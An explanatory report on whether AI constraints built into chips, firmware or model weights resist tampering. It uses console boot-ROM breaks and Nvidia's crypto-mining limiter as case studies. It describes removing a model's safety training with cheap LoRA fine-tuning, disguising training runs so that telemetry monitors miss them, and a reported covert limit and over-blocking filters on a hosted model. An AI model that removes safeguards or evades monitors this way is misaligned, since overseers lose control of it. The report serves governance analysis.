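# Does fixing AI constraints in hardware, firmware or model weights make them harder to tamper with?

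## What it means to fix an AI constraint in hardware, firmware or weights

An AI constraint is a limit, set by someone other than the user, on what an AI system or the chip running it will do. One example is a chatbot's refusal to help make a nerve agent. Another, which several researchers have proposed, is a data-centre chip that slows drastically when its licence expires. Many constraints in use today are ordinary software, which a company runs on its own machines and can rewrite at any time. Some researchers and policy groups want to build constraints into the chips, the firmware (low-level software stored in a device, which runs before and beneath the operating system) or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves). They expect this to protect against tampering, which here means changing a device, its firmware or a model's weights or internal state so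 that a constraint no longer holds.

The best-known statement of the idea for chips is *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They had mainly export controls in mind. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers get round the restrictions. The paper proposes a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware was up to date and its operating licence valid, and would block the chip if either check failed. Much of the technology already exists, according to the paper. Apple uses on-chip features to keep unauthorised apps off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres.

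Chip makers do not usually build the commercial versions of these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand, and CNAS estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them. Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, says that hardware may resist tampering better than software does if its makers implement it correctly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that software safeguards and institutional oversight rest on a foundation that nobody can verify without hardware checks.

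*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives working definitions of four kinds of protection against tampering. A tamper-proof measure makes tampering impossible for every relevant attacker, given that attacker's skills and budget. A tamper-resistant measure raises the cost of tampering beyond the budgets of some attackers but not all. A tamper-evident measure doesn't prevent tampering but lets an inspector detect it quickly and cheaply. A tamper-responsive device reacts to an attack, for instance by erasing its keys. By these definitions, somebody can always break a tamper-resistant constraint, so the claim that hardware resists tampering is about how much an attack costs and who can afford it.

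### Where a constraint can sit

A constraint is easiest to change when it is software on the provider's own servers. A typical example is a classifier, a small separate model that screens each request before the main model answers it. The provider can adjust the classifier without changing the main model, and the user never has a copy of either.

A constraint can also be fixed in a model's weights. Developers shape a finished model's behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and chatbots decline dangerous requests largely because of it. To change that behaviour, the developer has to train and test the model again. But anyone else who has the weights can also train the model to behave as they like. They can even leave the original weights unchanged and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. The common type is called LoRA.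 *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reports that Lermen and colleagues used LoRA to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and change its weights.

Firmware is harder for an outsider to replace, because manufacturers sign it. The manufacturer computes a signature with a private key, and the device accepts only firmware whose signature matches the public key stored inside. As a short-term measure, CNAS suggested a firmware update that would put an early form of operating licence on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The manufacturer can later revise such a constraint with another signed update, but the chip's owner would need the private key or a security flaw to change it.

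Nobody can rewrite the parts of a chip below the firmware. The boot ROM is the first code a chip runs, and it is fixed at manufacture. One-time fuses are microscopic links that the maker, or the chip itself, can burn once and never restore. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would hold the licence issuer's public key in unmodifiable memory, so that an owner could not swap in their own key and issue licences.

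These lower layers work together as a boot chain. When the device powers on, the boot ROM runs and checks the signature on the next piece of code. If the signature is valid, that code runs and checks the piece after it, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the device stops. Engineers call the first link the root of trust, meaning the component or key that all later checks depend on and that nothing else checks. A flaw in the boot ROM stays in every chip already sold, but the maker can fix a flaw higher in the chain by signing a corrected version and revoking the old one. Revocation means withdrawing trust from a key or a piece of signed software after release.

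The most permanent option is to wire one particular model's weights into silicon, so that the chip's circuits themselves store them. A talking appliance built around such a chip would run that model for as long as it lasted, and changing the weights would require a new chip.

This order runs from what the constraint's author can change most easily to what the author cannot change at all. It does not rank how hard each constraint is for an attacker to change. Downloaded weights come later in the order than a server-side filter, but a user can alter them far more easily because the user has them. A filter can be strong or worthless depending on whose machine it runs on. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer can ship input and output filters with an open-weight model, but anyone running the model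 can trivially switch them off.

When an attacker has the device, building a constraint deeper into it can make tampering harder, but the constraint takes longer to deploy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) compares two versions of an off-switch that stops a chip without current authorisation. The firmware version uses security hardware that chips already have and is the fastest to deploy, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. The silicon version would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each checking for authorisation separately. The paper describes this version as significantly more secure, but it would have to wait for new generations of chips and would not cover those already in use.

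### Limits on computing and limits on behaviour

Constraints in chips and constraints in models limit different things, although proposals for the two often appear side by side, as if they differed only in strength.

Researchers call the chip proposals hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are security features built into an AI chip to verify or restrict the chip's use. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives three examples. One estimates roughly where a chip is from how quickly it answers a signal. Another caps the number of chips that can exchange data at high speed, to stop buyers from assembling a cluster large enough to train a frontier model. The third, offline licensing, lets a chip perform a set amount of work and then throttles it until it receives a new licence. None of these mechanisms controls what a model tells its user.

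Licensing shows most clearly how constraints in a chip differ from constraints in a model's weights. O'Gara and colleagues divide the licensing mechanism into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The meter might count clock cycles, arithmetic operations, data moved or energy used. It would record a clock cycle the same way whether the chip was working on a chemistry lesson or a chemical weapon. A chip with its licence intact would therefore run a model at full speed even if all the model's refusals had been removed. Conversely, a refusal trained into the weights holds or fails in much the same way whichever chip runs the model.

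Constraints in hardware or firmware can overlap with constraints in a model's weights. With attestation, a chip produces a signed statement of which hardware and software it is running, which could in principle let a distant party confirm that a particular model was running with its filters in place. If a manufacturer wires a model into silicon, the hardware itself encodes the model's behaviour. Outside those cases, the success of a constraint in hardware or firmware is poor evidence that one in weights will hold, and vice versa. If a games console rejects pirated discs for a decade, that is some reason to think a chip could enforce a licence, but almost no reason to think a language model will still behave well after fine-tuning.

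### Who attacks, and with what in hand

Much of chip security was developed to protect a machine's owner from outsiders. With a constraint on AI, the users themselves may be the attackers, as O'Gara and colleagues observe, which weakens some of the evidence from existing products. One example is trusted execution environments, the parts of a processor meant to keep code and data private even from the machine's operator. According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), current versions are not secure against physical attack and assume an honest manufacturer.

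The weakest attacker is a remote user, who reaches the system only over a network. They can try cleverly worded prompts and, if the provider sells fine-tuning, submit data for it, but they cannot access the weights or the chip directly.

An owner with physical possession of the device is in a much better position to tamper with it. Owners can work in private, take as long as they want and ruin a few units while learning. O'Gara and colleagues note falling prices for scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's design, and for focused ion beams, which can alter its circuits after manufacture. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges that a well-resourced private group could already buy tools for extracting secrets from a chip's power draw or for disturbing its voltage at a chosen moment. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model has the same advantages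 as a device owner, and can work on a rented computer without a microscope.

Insiders and manufacturers need not break in, because they hold the signing keys, write the firmware or handle the chip before the customer receives it. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, says that up to ten parties may get access to a chip during packaging, testing and the other steps before delivery.

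A state can do everything on this list and also has specialised laboratories, but Ansari argues that it could not plausibly open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. The more serious danger is that a state becomes an insider by getting into the supply chain and planting a weakness during design, packaging or manufacturing, so that a whole production run carries it.

The 2024 CNAS report sorts the settings in which a chip might have to resist attack by how much attackers spend and how much they want to avoid being caught. In a minimally adversarial setting, they spend little and badly want to avoid being caught. In a covertly adversarial one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial one, they spend heavily and do not care who knows. Ansari builds on this to argue that getting round the constraint should cost companies and private groups more than complying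 with it, and that a state that attacks its own chips should leave traces for inspectors to find, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs of diverted nuclear material. Ansari considers tamper-proofing the wrong standard to demand. This approach is reasonable for the parties to a treaty, who have let the inspectors in and have something to lose, but it does little about smugglers, whose chips inspectors will never see.

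### The hosted model as a baseline

Whether an embedded constraint is "harder to tamper with" depends on the alternative. Almost any embedded constraint looks hard to tamper with compared with a filter stored in a folder on the user's own computer. The fairer comparison is with a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers while users send requests and receive answers. Users hold neither the weights nor the filters, and the provider can repair both in one place.

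For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, building cutting-edge AI and distillation (training another model on this one's answers), according to *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5*. The safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus, instead. Anthropic's early figure was that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable's own responses, and the company admitted that the filters would block some harmless requests at first (Fortune, 2026).

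The changes after the launch show how quickly a company can alter a hosted constraint. A day after the launch, Anthropic reversed a policy that had covertly limited the model's use for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). When it later redeployed the model, it added a new classifier, which caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. In August it loosened the biology filter, which cut the number of blocks by about 85%, but it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Within about two months, the company tightened one constraint, loosened another and dropped a third, without customers having to replace or install anything.

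Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside evaluation found the update excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. If the same fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, OpenAI could have published a better version, but it would have had no reliable way to stop people using and sharing the copies they already had. People were downloading that model more than three million times a month.

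The baseline also has weaknesses. Users can talk hosted models out of their refusals, and a provider that sells fine-tuning lets customers change the model's behaviour remotely. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections this way, in work that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also describes. The provider can still inspect the training data or shut down the service, but nobody can do either for a downloaded copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds safeguards much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Most of that difference would disappear if someone stole a hosted model's weights. Users also have to trust the provider, because a provider that can repair a constraint for everyone at once can also impose one without telling them, as happened with the covert limit on Fable 5.

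Hosting is not always possible. An exporter that has sold a chip no longer controls the facility where it runs, and a developer that has published a model's weights no longer controls how others run the model. An embedded constraint may be the only technical constraint available to them, so it could still be worth having even if it is much less effective than hosting.

### Four questions for every case

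Games consoles, graphics cards, data-centre processors and language models have little in common as machines. Four questions make them comparable.

Who holds the device largely determines which attackers matter. For a chip in a guarded data centre, they are mostly remote users and staff. If the same chip is in a smuggler's warehouse, the attacker is an owner with time and tools. A design that has only been exposed to remote users and staff has not been shown to withstand that kind of owner.

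Breaking a constraint can take money, time, skill and equipment, and the first break may take far more of these than the hundredth. A team might spend years finding a flaw and then publish a tool that anyone can run in a minute. It might instead find a method that requires a laboratory and careful manual work every time.

Whether one break works on every copy often matters more for large-scale security than how hard the first break is. A physical attack that an expert must repeat on each chip leaves most chips constrained, whereas a stolen signing key or a modified set of weights posted online lets other people bypass the constraint without repeating the original work. Designers can try to limit the damage. In the licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each licence is tied to one chip, so a copied licence is useless elsewhere. They also suggest varying chip designs so that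 one successful method works on only a fraction of chips.

The more permanent a constraint is, the harder it is to correct, meaning to repair, revise or withdraw after release. The security module in the CNAS proposal would force users to install patched firmware once someone had found a flaw, which is an advantage over a boot ROM, where the flaw would be permanent. But anyone who stole the signing key, or pressured the person who holds it, could use the same update channel to remove the constraint. An owner may also prefer to run older firmware with a known flaw. O'Gara and colleagues address the equivalent problem for licences by numbering them in sequence and having the chip reject any number lower than the last one it used. That protection depends on the memory that stores the last number, which the owner can physically access and try to tamper with.

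## The Xbox One: restrictions held in a chip for twelve years

Microsoft's Xbox One games console is the best historical evidence that a constraint can survive for years inside a device that its attackers own. The console would run only software that Microsoft had signed, much as the chips in the CNAS proposal would work only with a valid licence. Owners had a motive to break this constraint, because a console without it could run pirated games, cheats and home-made programs. The Xbox One went on sale on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly broke its boot ROM until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented an attack at the RE//verse conference.

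Earlier consoles did much worse. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) says that makers had tried to prevent piracy on almost every console since the first Atari, and that hackers had defeated every attempt. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer who worked on the Xbox One's security, gave that talk when the console had gone nearly six years without a crack that allowed piracy or cheating. He claimed the same for Sony's PlayStation 4, but Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* says that people considered the PlayStation 4 jailbroken, or freed from the maker's limits on what software it will run, by 2016. If Kotaku is right, the Xbox One's record is unusual even for its generation.

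### What Microsoft fixed and what it could update

The Xbox One's designers had to treat the owner as the attacker. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of Chen's talk, gives the commercial reason. Console makers sell the machine for less than it costs to build and earn the money back on games, so piracy can threaten a company's survival.

Microsoft therefore trusted only the main chip, a custom design it made with AMD. The chip's features were so small (28 nanometres) that the designers thought no owner could alter them at a reasonable cost. But an owner could attach a device that imitated the hard drive or the memory, so the designers assumed that any data from those parts might be false, and that attackers would have access to every pin on the chip.

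A small security processor inside the chip controlled start-up, and its boot ROM was the root of trust. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* puts the ROM at about 64 kilobytes, of which only about 19 were executable code. Microsoft reviewed this code heavily and added defences against physical interference, such as random delays that made the chip's behaviour hard to time.

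Almost everything above the boot ROM could be replaced. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the abstract of Gaasedelen's talk, lists these layers as the system firmware, the hypervisor (which keeps the console's operating systems apart), the kernel (the core of an operating system) and the programs that users run. Microsoft signed and protected each one separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, so an attacker who broke one version could not use it to decrypt or run the next. Fuses let Microsoft revoke old software, and a further check stopped owners from going back to it. Only the few kilobytes of code that checked this software were permanent, and Microsoft could still repair the rest.

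According to 3mdeb, Microsoft also wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. It did not plan for attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on chip makers' analysis tools. Chen described a group that had bought several Xbox consoles and taken the silicon apart layer by layer to defeat its protections, although 3mdeb does not say which model they were. In O'Gara and colleagues' terms, the console was tamper-resistant, and nobody at Microsoft seems to have thought it was tamper-proof.

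A $600 target makes sense against piracy, because few players will spend that much to avoid paying for games. It would be far too low for an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, since a smuggler could treat $600 a chip as a minor expense. The Xbox One is good evidence that engineers can push the cost of tampering above a chosen figure, but it gives little indication of whether they could reach the much higher figure an AI chip would need.

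### Did anyone want to break in?

The restrictions may have held partly because Microsoft gave many would-be attackers what they wanted. Since 2016, owners have been able to turn on an official developer mode and install their own apps, including emulators, which are programs that imitate older consoles. Modern Vintage Gamer, a YouTuber who covers console hacking, argues that this probably removed much of the motivation to break in, according to Kotaku. Any retail console can use the mode, but it can't play retail games while the mode is on, according to Microsoft's *Xbox Developer Mode activation*. The mode therefore gave hobbyists most of what they wanted without helping pirates.

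It would be a mistake to credit developer mode with the whole twelve years.

The mode arrived more than two years after launch. By then, according to Kotaku's dates, hackers were already breaking the PlayStation 4's security. Pirates still had a reason to attack the Xbox One, though they may have depended on hobbyists to find a flaw. The PlayStation 4 was also a more attractive target because it outsold the Xbox One two to one. Motive affects how hard people try to break a console's security. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reports that efforts to jailbreak the PlayStation 5 surged after Sony announced that it would stop making game discs for new titles by 2028.

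Nobody can say how much the Xbox One's restrictions held because of their design and how much because the motive to break them was weak. With AI chips, though, the motive would not be weak. An exporter can't offer an equivalent of developer mode, because smugglers want the very computing that the constraint forbids.

### The 2026 break

The difficulty of the successful attack is better evidence of the design's strength than the number of years it took. Gaasedelen's attack, which he named Bliss, uses voltage glitching, a known type of attack that disturbs a chip's power supply to make it err. It requires physical possession of the console and soldering on its main board. TechSpot reports that Gaasedelen also built his own instruments to observe what the chip was doing. According to Semiconductor Engineering, repeating the work is far beyond most development teams.

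The attack is also unreliable. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds once an attacker has tuned the equipment, and the tuning takes millions of runs. Windows Report's *Xbox One Security Streak Broken After Console Reportedly Hacked* cites an estimate of one in a million, but Semiconductor Engineering's figure of one in 10,000 is better supported, because it comes from two steps that each succeed about one time in a hundred. Such low odds are less of an obstacle than they seem, since a machine can keep restarting the console unattended. At an illustrative rate of one attempt per second, 10,000 attempts would take less than three hours.

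A successful attempt gives the attacker complete control, and no update can repair the flaw. Gaasedelen said in the talk, "If we compromise the boot ROM, we compromise everything" (quoted in Pure Xbox, 2026). The attacker can run unsigned code at every level and decrypt games and firmware, according to a news report quoted in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026).

The attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or X. *Hardening With Hardware*, a Microsoft presentation (Weston, 2018), lists protection against glitching among the Xbox One X's features. Microsoft had therefore improved new consoles years before anyone publicly broke the original model, but it could not fix the original consoles. The later models may also have flaws that nobody has found or published.

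Attackers have to modify every console on which they want to run unapproved software, but they only have to decrypt a game once, because other people can then copy the file without modifying any hardware. The attack now takes a specialist, but TechSpot mentions speculation that developers will build a modchip, a small add-on that would automate the attack and only need to be installed.

The damage to Microsoft is probably small, because newer consoles have largely replaced the Xbox One. A constraint that outlasts a product's commercial life has mostly served its purpose, which is a point in favour of embedding constraints. AI chips lose much of their value as faster ones appear, so a chip constraint might not need to last twelve years either.

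### Flaws that the makers could repair

In 2024, researchers Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, an attack on the Xbox's updatable software. It worked on the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series consoles. Owners did not have to open the console because the attack used an ordinary app, Game Script. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw, removed the app from its store and blacklisted it. Microsoft could withdraw the app easily because it ran both the store and the console's software. Revoking signed software is much harder on personal computers, which many companies supply.

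Even before the repair, the flaw gave attackers control only of the part of the system that runs apps, which developer mode also opens, according to De Meo in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*. One of the exploit's developers said it was not a jailbreak. Bliss takes more work than this easily shared, short-lived attack from 2024, but it gives attackers complete control and is permanent.

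A more recent case suggests that flaws in updatable software are getting easier to find. In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid published a jailbreak of Nintendo's Switch 2 that needed no changes to the hardware. It took about two weeks of substantial effort with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Hajhamid (2026), in *jailbreaking the switch 2*. Codex had failed when Hajhamid simply gave it the goal. Nintendo's update of 10 November reportedly fixed the flaw, less than three weeks after the jailbreak made the news (Doolan (2026), in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit*). Nobody has shown that AI would speed up an attack like Gaasedelen's by as much, but a designer who expects a new chip's restrictions to hold for twelve years should allow for attackers with better tools than those of 2013.

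### Two boot ROMs that failed sooner

The original Nintendo Switch, built around an Nvidia chip, went on sale in March 2017. In April 2018, Kate Temkin and the console-hacking group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM. Exploiting it took a computer, a cable and a part worth a few dollars, and it worked on every Switch sold up to then, roughly 15 million consoles. *The Power of Physical Access* (Trent, 2019) used the Switch modding community as an example of what attackers "with little to no funding" can do, and argued that such protections will always fail against people who hold the device. At that point, the Xbox One's protections had held for more than five years.

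Nvidia's design allowed small corrections to the boot ROM in the factory but none afterwards. Nintendo banned modified consoles from its online services but could not remove the flaw from consoles it had already sold. It began selling corrected units in 2018 and moved to a revised chip in 2019. By 2020 a group called Team Xecuter was selling modchips for the newer consoles as well.

Apple had the same problem in September 2019, when a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a boot ROM flaw in every iPhone from the 4S (2011) to the X (2017). An attacker needed the phone and a cable, and had to repeat the attack after each restart. Apple could not fix the flaw in phones it had already sold, but the models it introduced from 2018 on did not have it.

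The flaw remained, but Apple could still limit the damage by updating a second component. Most of the affected phones had a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that guards the user's encrypted data, and checkm8 alone did not defeat it. In 2020 Apple updated the Enclave's software so that on the 2017 phones it would not unlock that data after such an attack.

All three companies made their first piece of code permanent, so permanence cannot explain why one lasted twelve years and another thirteen months. The Switch and iPhone flaws were programming mistakes that an attacker could exploit through a cable, whereas Gaasedelen had to make the Xbox One's hardware malfunction. Results vary as widely among server chips, some of which researchers have broken with cheap equipment. Careful design made the Xbox One hard to break. Permanence mattered only after someone broke it, because the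 only complete repair was to sell people a different chip. Console and phone owners often buy the new model anyway, but a smuggler with a stock of vulnerable AI chips would have good reason to keep them.

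## Nvidia's cryptocurrency mining limiter

The Xbox One only had to check whether Microsoft had signed a program. Blocking a certain kind of work is harder because the chip must detect that work no matter who wrote the program. The closest precedent is a limit that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, began putting on its GeForce graphics cards in February 2021. Nvidia meant the limit to cut the cards' speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum by about half without slowing games. By May 2022, anyone could download software that restored full mining speed on most of these cards.

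### What the limiter had to do

Ethereum miners earned money by repeating one calculation, called a hash, as many times a second as they could. Graphics cards did this well. In early 2021, a single RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card, could earn about $15 a day, and professional miners bought cards by the pallet (Smith and Cutress, 2021, *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*). Stores sold out of the cards gamers wanted to buy.

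Nvidia announced the limiter on 18 February 2021, a week before its RTX 3060 card went on sale. Wuebbling (2021) wrote in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver, the software through which a computer controls it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by around 50%. Nvidia launched a separate line of cards for miners at the same time. It had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart, because miners had sold off so many used gaming cards after the previous boom that they hurt its sales.

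The limiter also had to resist removal on computers that the miners controlled. Nvidia first said that nobody could hack the software to remove it. It then said, more carefully, that "a secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented removal, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*. In practice this meant signature checks on the driver and the firmware.

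Smith and Cutress were sceptical on the day of the announcement. They wrote that miners would need to hack only one driver, which every RTX 3060 could then use. Nvidia also could not slow the cards it had already sold, since their owners could keep their existing drivers.

### From launch to withdrawal

Nvidia broke the first version of the limiter itself in March 2021, when it gave developers and Windows testers a driver, numbered 470.05, that lacked part of it. The RTX 3060's mining speed rose from 25 million hashes a second to between 45 and 50 million, according to Notebookcheck. Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it down, but people had already copied it. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it,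 and that it had no expiry date. Some of the limiter's other checks still worked, though, and the driver ran only on Windows, while most industrial miners preferred Linux.

Nvidia restored the limit in driver 466.27, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. In May 2021 it began selling RTX 3060, 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 cards with a second version of the limiter. The firmware on these cards did not work with older drivers that lacked the limiter, according to Smith (2021) in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. Most of these models had originally sold without a limit, so Nvidia had its partners label the new cards "Lite Hash Rate". Wuebbling confirmed in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards customers had already bought stayed as they were.

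Miners partly bypassed the second version of the limiter in less than three months. On 15 August 2021, an update to NBMiner, a popular mining program, raised the speed of limited cards from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal, according to TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). An RTX 3060 Ti could then compute up to 41 million hashes a second, compared with about 60 million without a limit.

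Nine months later, in May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that fully removed the limit from most cards. In one test an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 million hashes a second, up from between 85 and 88 million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. The software worked only on Windows. It also failed on the RTX 3050 and the 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which reportedly had a newer limiter, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. Later that month NiceHash recovered about 90% of full speed on those two cards, which had both come out earlier that year, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

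In September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining. By 13 October Nvidia had dropped the limiter in driver 522.25 without mentioning the change in the release notes. A user discovered it when an RTX 3080 Ti began mining at twice its usual speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

The second version partly worked. Miners who bought the newly made cards got half speed for nearly three months, about 70% for the next nine, and full speed only for the last four months of Ethereum mining. By May 2022 most cards needed close to a year of mining to pay for themselves, so losing 30% of their output mattered. But the limiter did little for gamers. TechPowerUp attributes the fall in card prices to the crash in cryptocurrencies and the end of Ethereum mining.

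### A hardware claim that rested on software

PC Gamer described the limiter as software in February 2021, but by May 2022 the magazine was calling it "hardware-based". Nvidia had encouraged that reading by describing a handshake with the chip. In October 2022, a new driver was enough to restore full speed to the RTX 3080 Ti, which Nvidia had never sold without the limiter. This showed that the limiting depended on the driver, although the chip and firmware helped to guard the limiter.

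The handshake may never have failed, because miners could apparently mine faster with the signed software in place, without forging a signature. Nvidia had signed the faulty driver of March 2021, and NBMiner's partial bypass worked with Nvidia's latest genuine drivers, according to Liu, in *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter, Restores 70% Performance*. A buyer or regulator who hears that an AI chip runs only signed firmware should therefore also ask how well that firmware enforces the limit.

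The bypasses also spread easily, because once NiceHash had done the difficult work, miners only had to install a program. Chris Rohlf (2024), a security engineer, argues that a limit on AI chips must be extremely costly to defeat, and that attackers must face that cost again for every chip. Nvidia's limiter did not meet this standard, since a bypass for one version could be reused on other cards with the same version. NiceHash's first full bypass did not work on the two newest cards, which had a different version, but this delayed miners by only a few weeks.

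### Recognising forbidden work

Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because it used a card's memory very heavily and read from it in an almost random order, which neither games nor most other programs do. Smith never saw the limiter slow anything else by mistake. Its weakness was its narrow target. Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, explained that early reports of miners cracking the RTX 3060 involved a different currency, which the limiter did not target. Nvidia could have added other currencies, but a broader definition would have risked slowing customers' scientific work.

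Slowing a chip is easier than deciding when to slow it. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) simulated small circuits that could cut a chip's AI performance by up to 80%, but they left the decision of when to do so to a separate mechanism. For AI, that mechanism might have to distinguish training, in which a developer adjusts a model's weights, from inference, in which someone runs the finished model, even though both do much the same arithmetic on the same chips.

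In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried to recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier that was right 98.2% of the time but wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that were not training. An inspector could ask about these false alarms, but a chip that automatically slowed any job it flagged would slow about 3% of legitimate ones.

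The classifier's average accuracy fell to 92.2% when the researchers disguised the training runs. They tried 20 families of disguise, such as mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining, and tested the classifier on each family without having trained it on that family. It caught only 43% of the runs that used the hardest disguise.

Hiding training slows it down because training includes a step that inference lacks, and this step takes about twice as much computation as running the model forwards. An operator can spread the extra work out or mix it with other work, but the chip still has to do it at some point. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, and told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy from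 five-second recordings. They then tested four disguises, which slowed training by 28% to 69%.

Those losses are comparable to the 50% that Nvidia wanted to impose on miners. Even a successful disguise might therefore slow the operator's chip considerably, which is the best argument for trying to recognise training at all. But the argument is weaker if developers can find better disguises than the researchers did. Miners cut their loss from 50% to about 30% and then to nothing as they learned more about the limiter, and AI developers would have more money to spend on avoiding detection.

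Three of the four disguises got past a strengthened version of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector less than 1% of the time. The fourth mixed small adapter updates into ordinary inference, and the detector caught it 48% to 88% of the time. An extra rule raised that to at least 98%, but the researchers wrote the rule with this disguise in mind, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the detector would catch a new one. They took all their measurements on a single H200.

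The readings must also be trustworthy. Software that the chip's operator controls collects the readings from built-in sensors, so the operator could invent them or replay a recording of permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that improving the classifier would not help against this. An inspector's own probe avoids the problem, but it requires access to the building and probably a continuous presence there, so it cannot be used on smuggled chips.

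The metered licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe do not need to recognise particular kinds of work, because they count all work alike. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power use, which Ansari says designers could adapt for metering. More ambitious designs, such as the FlexHEG proposal for chips that enforce rules on AI training, would need more information about what the chip is doing.

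Nvidia has since applied a similar limit to AI work. Its RTX 5090D, made for China to satisfy American export rules, has the same listed hardware specifications as the ordinary RTX 5090 but 29% less AI performance. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* relays a forum user's report that the card locks itself after three seconds when it detects AI inference or mining, although generative AI apparently still runs. If that is right, the new limiter also recognises only some of the work it is meant to restrict. Nvidia locked the AI speed of the card's successor in firmware, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Second Best Not Good Enough, Says China*.

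### The power to withdraw a limit

Nvidia could remove the mining limit in October 2022 because the limit was in the driver. If Nvidia had built it into the silicon, the cards would have kept it for as long as they worked. That would have done little harm, since nobody could mine Ethereum any more, but an outdated or mistaken limit on AI work could waste expensive chips for years.

In a later post, *No Backdoors, No Kill Switches, No Spyware*, Nvidia argued against hard-wiring kill switches into its chips and contrasted them with optional software features under the user's control. The mining limiter fit neither category, because Nvidia could remove it at any time but gave the card's owner no control over it.

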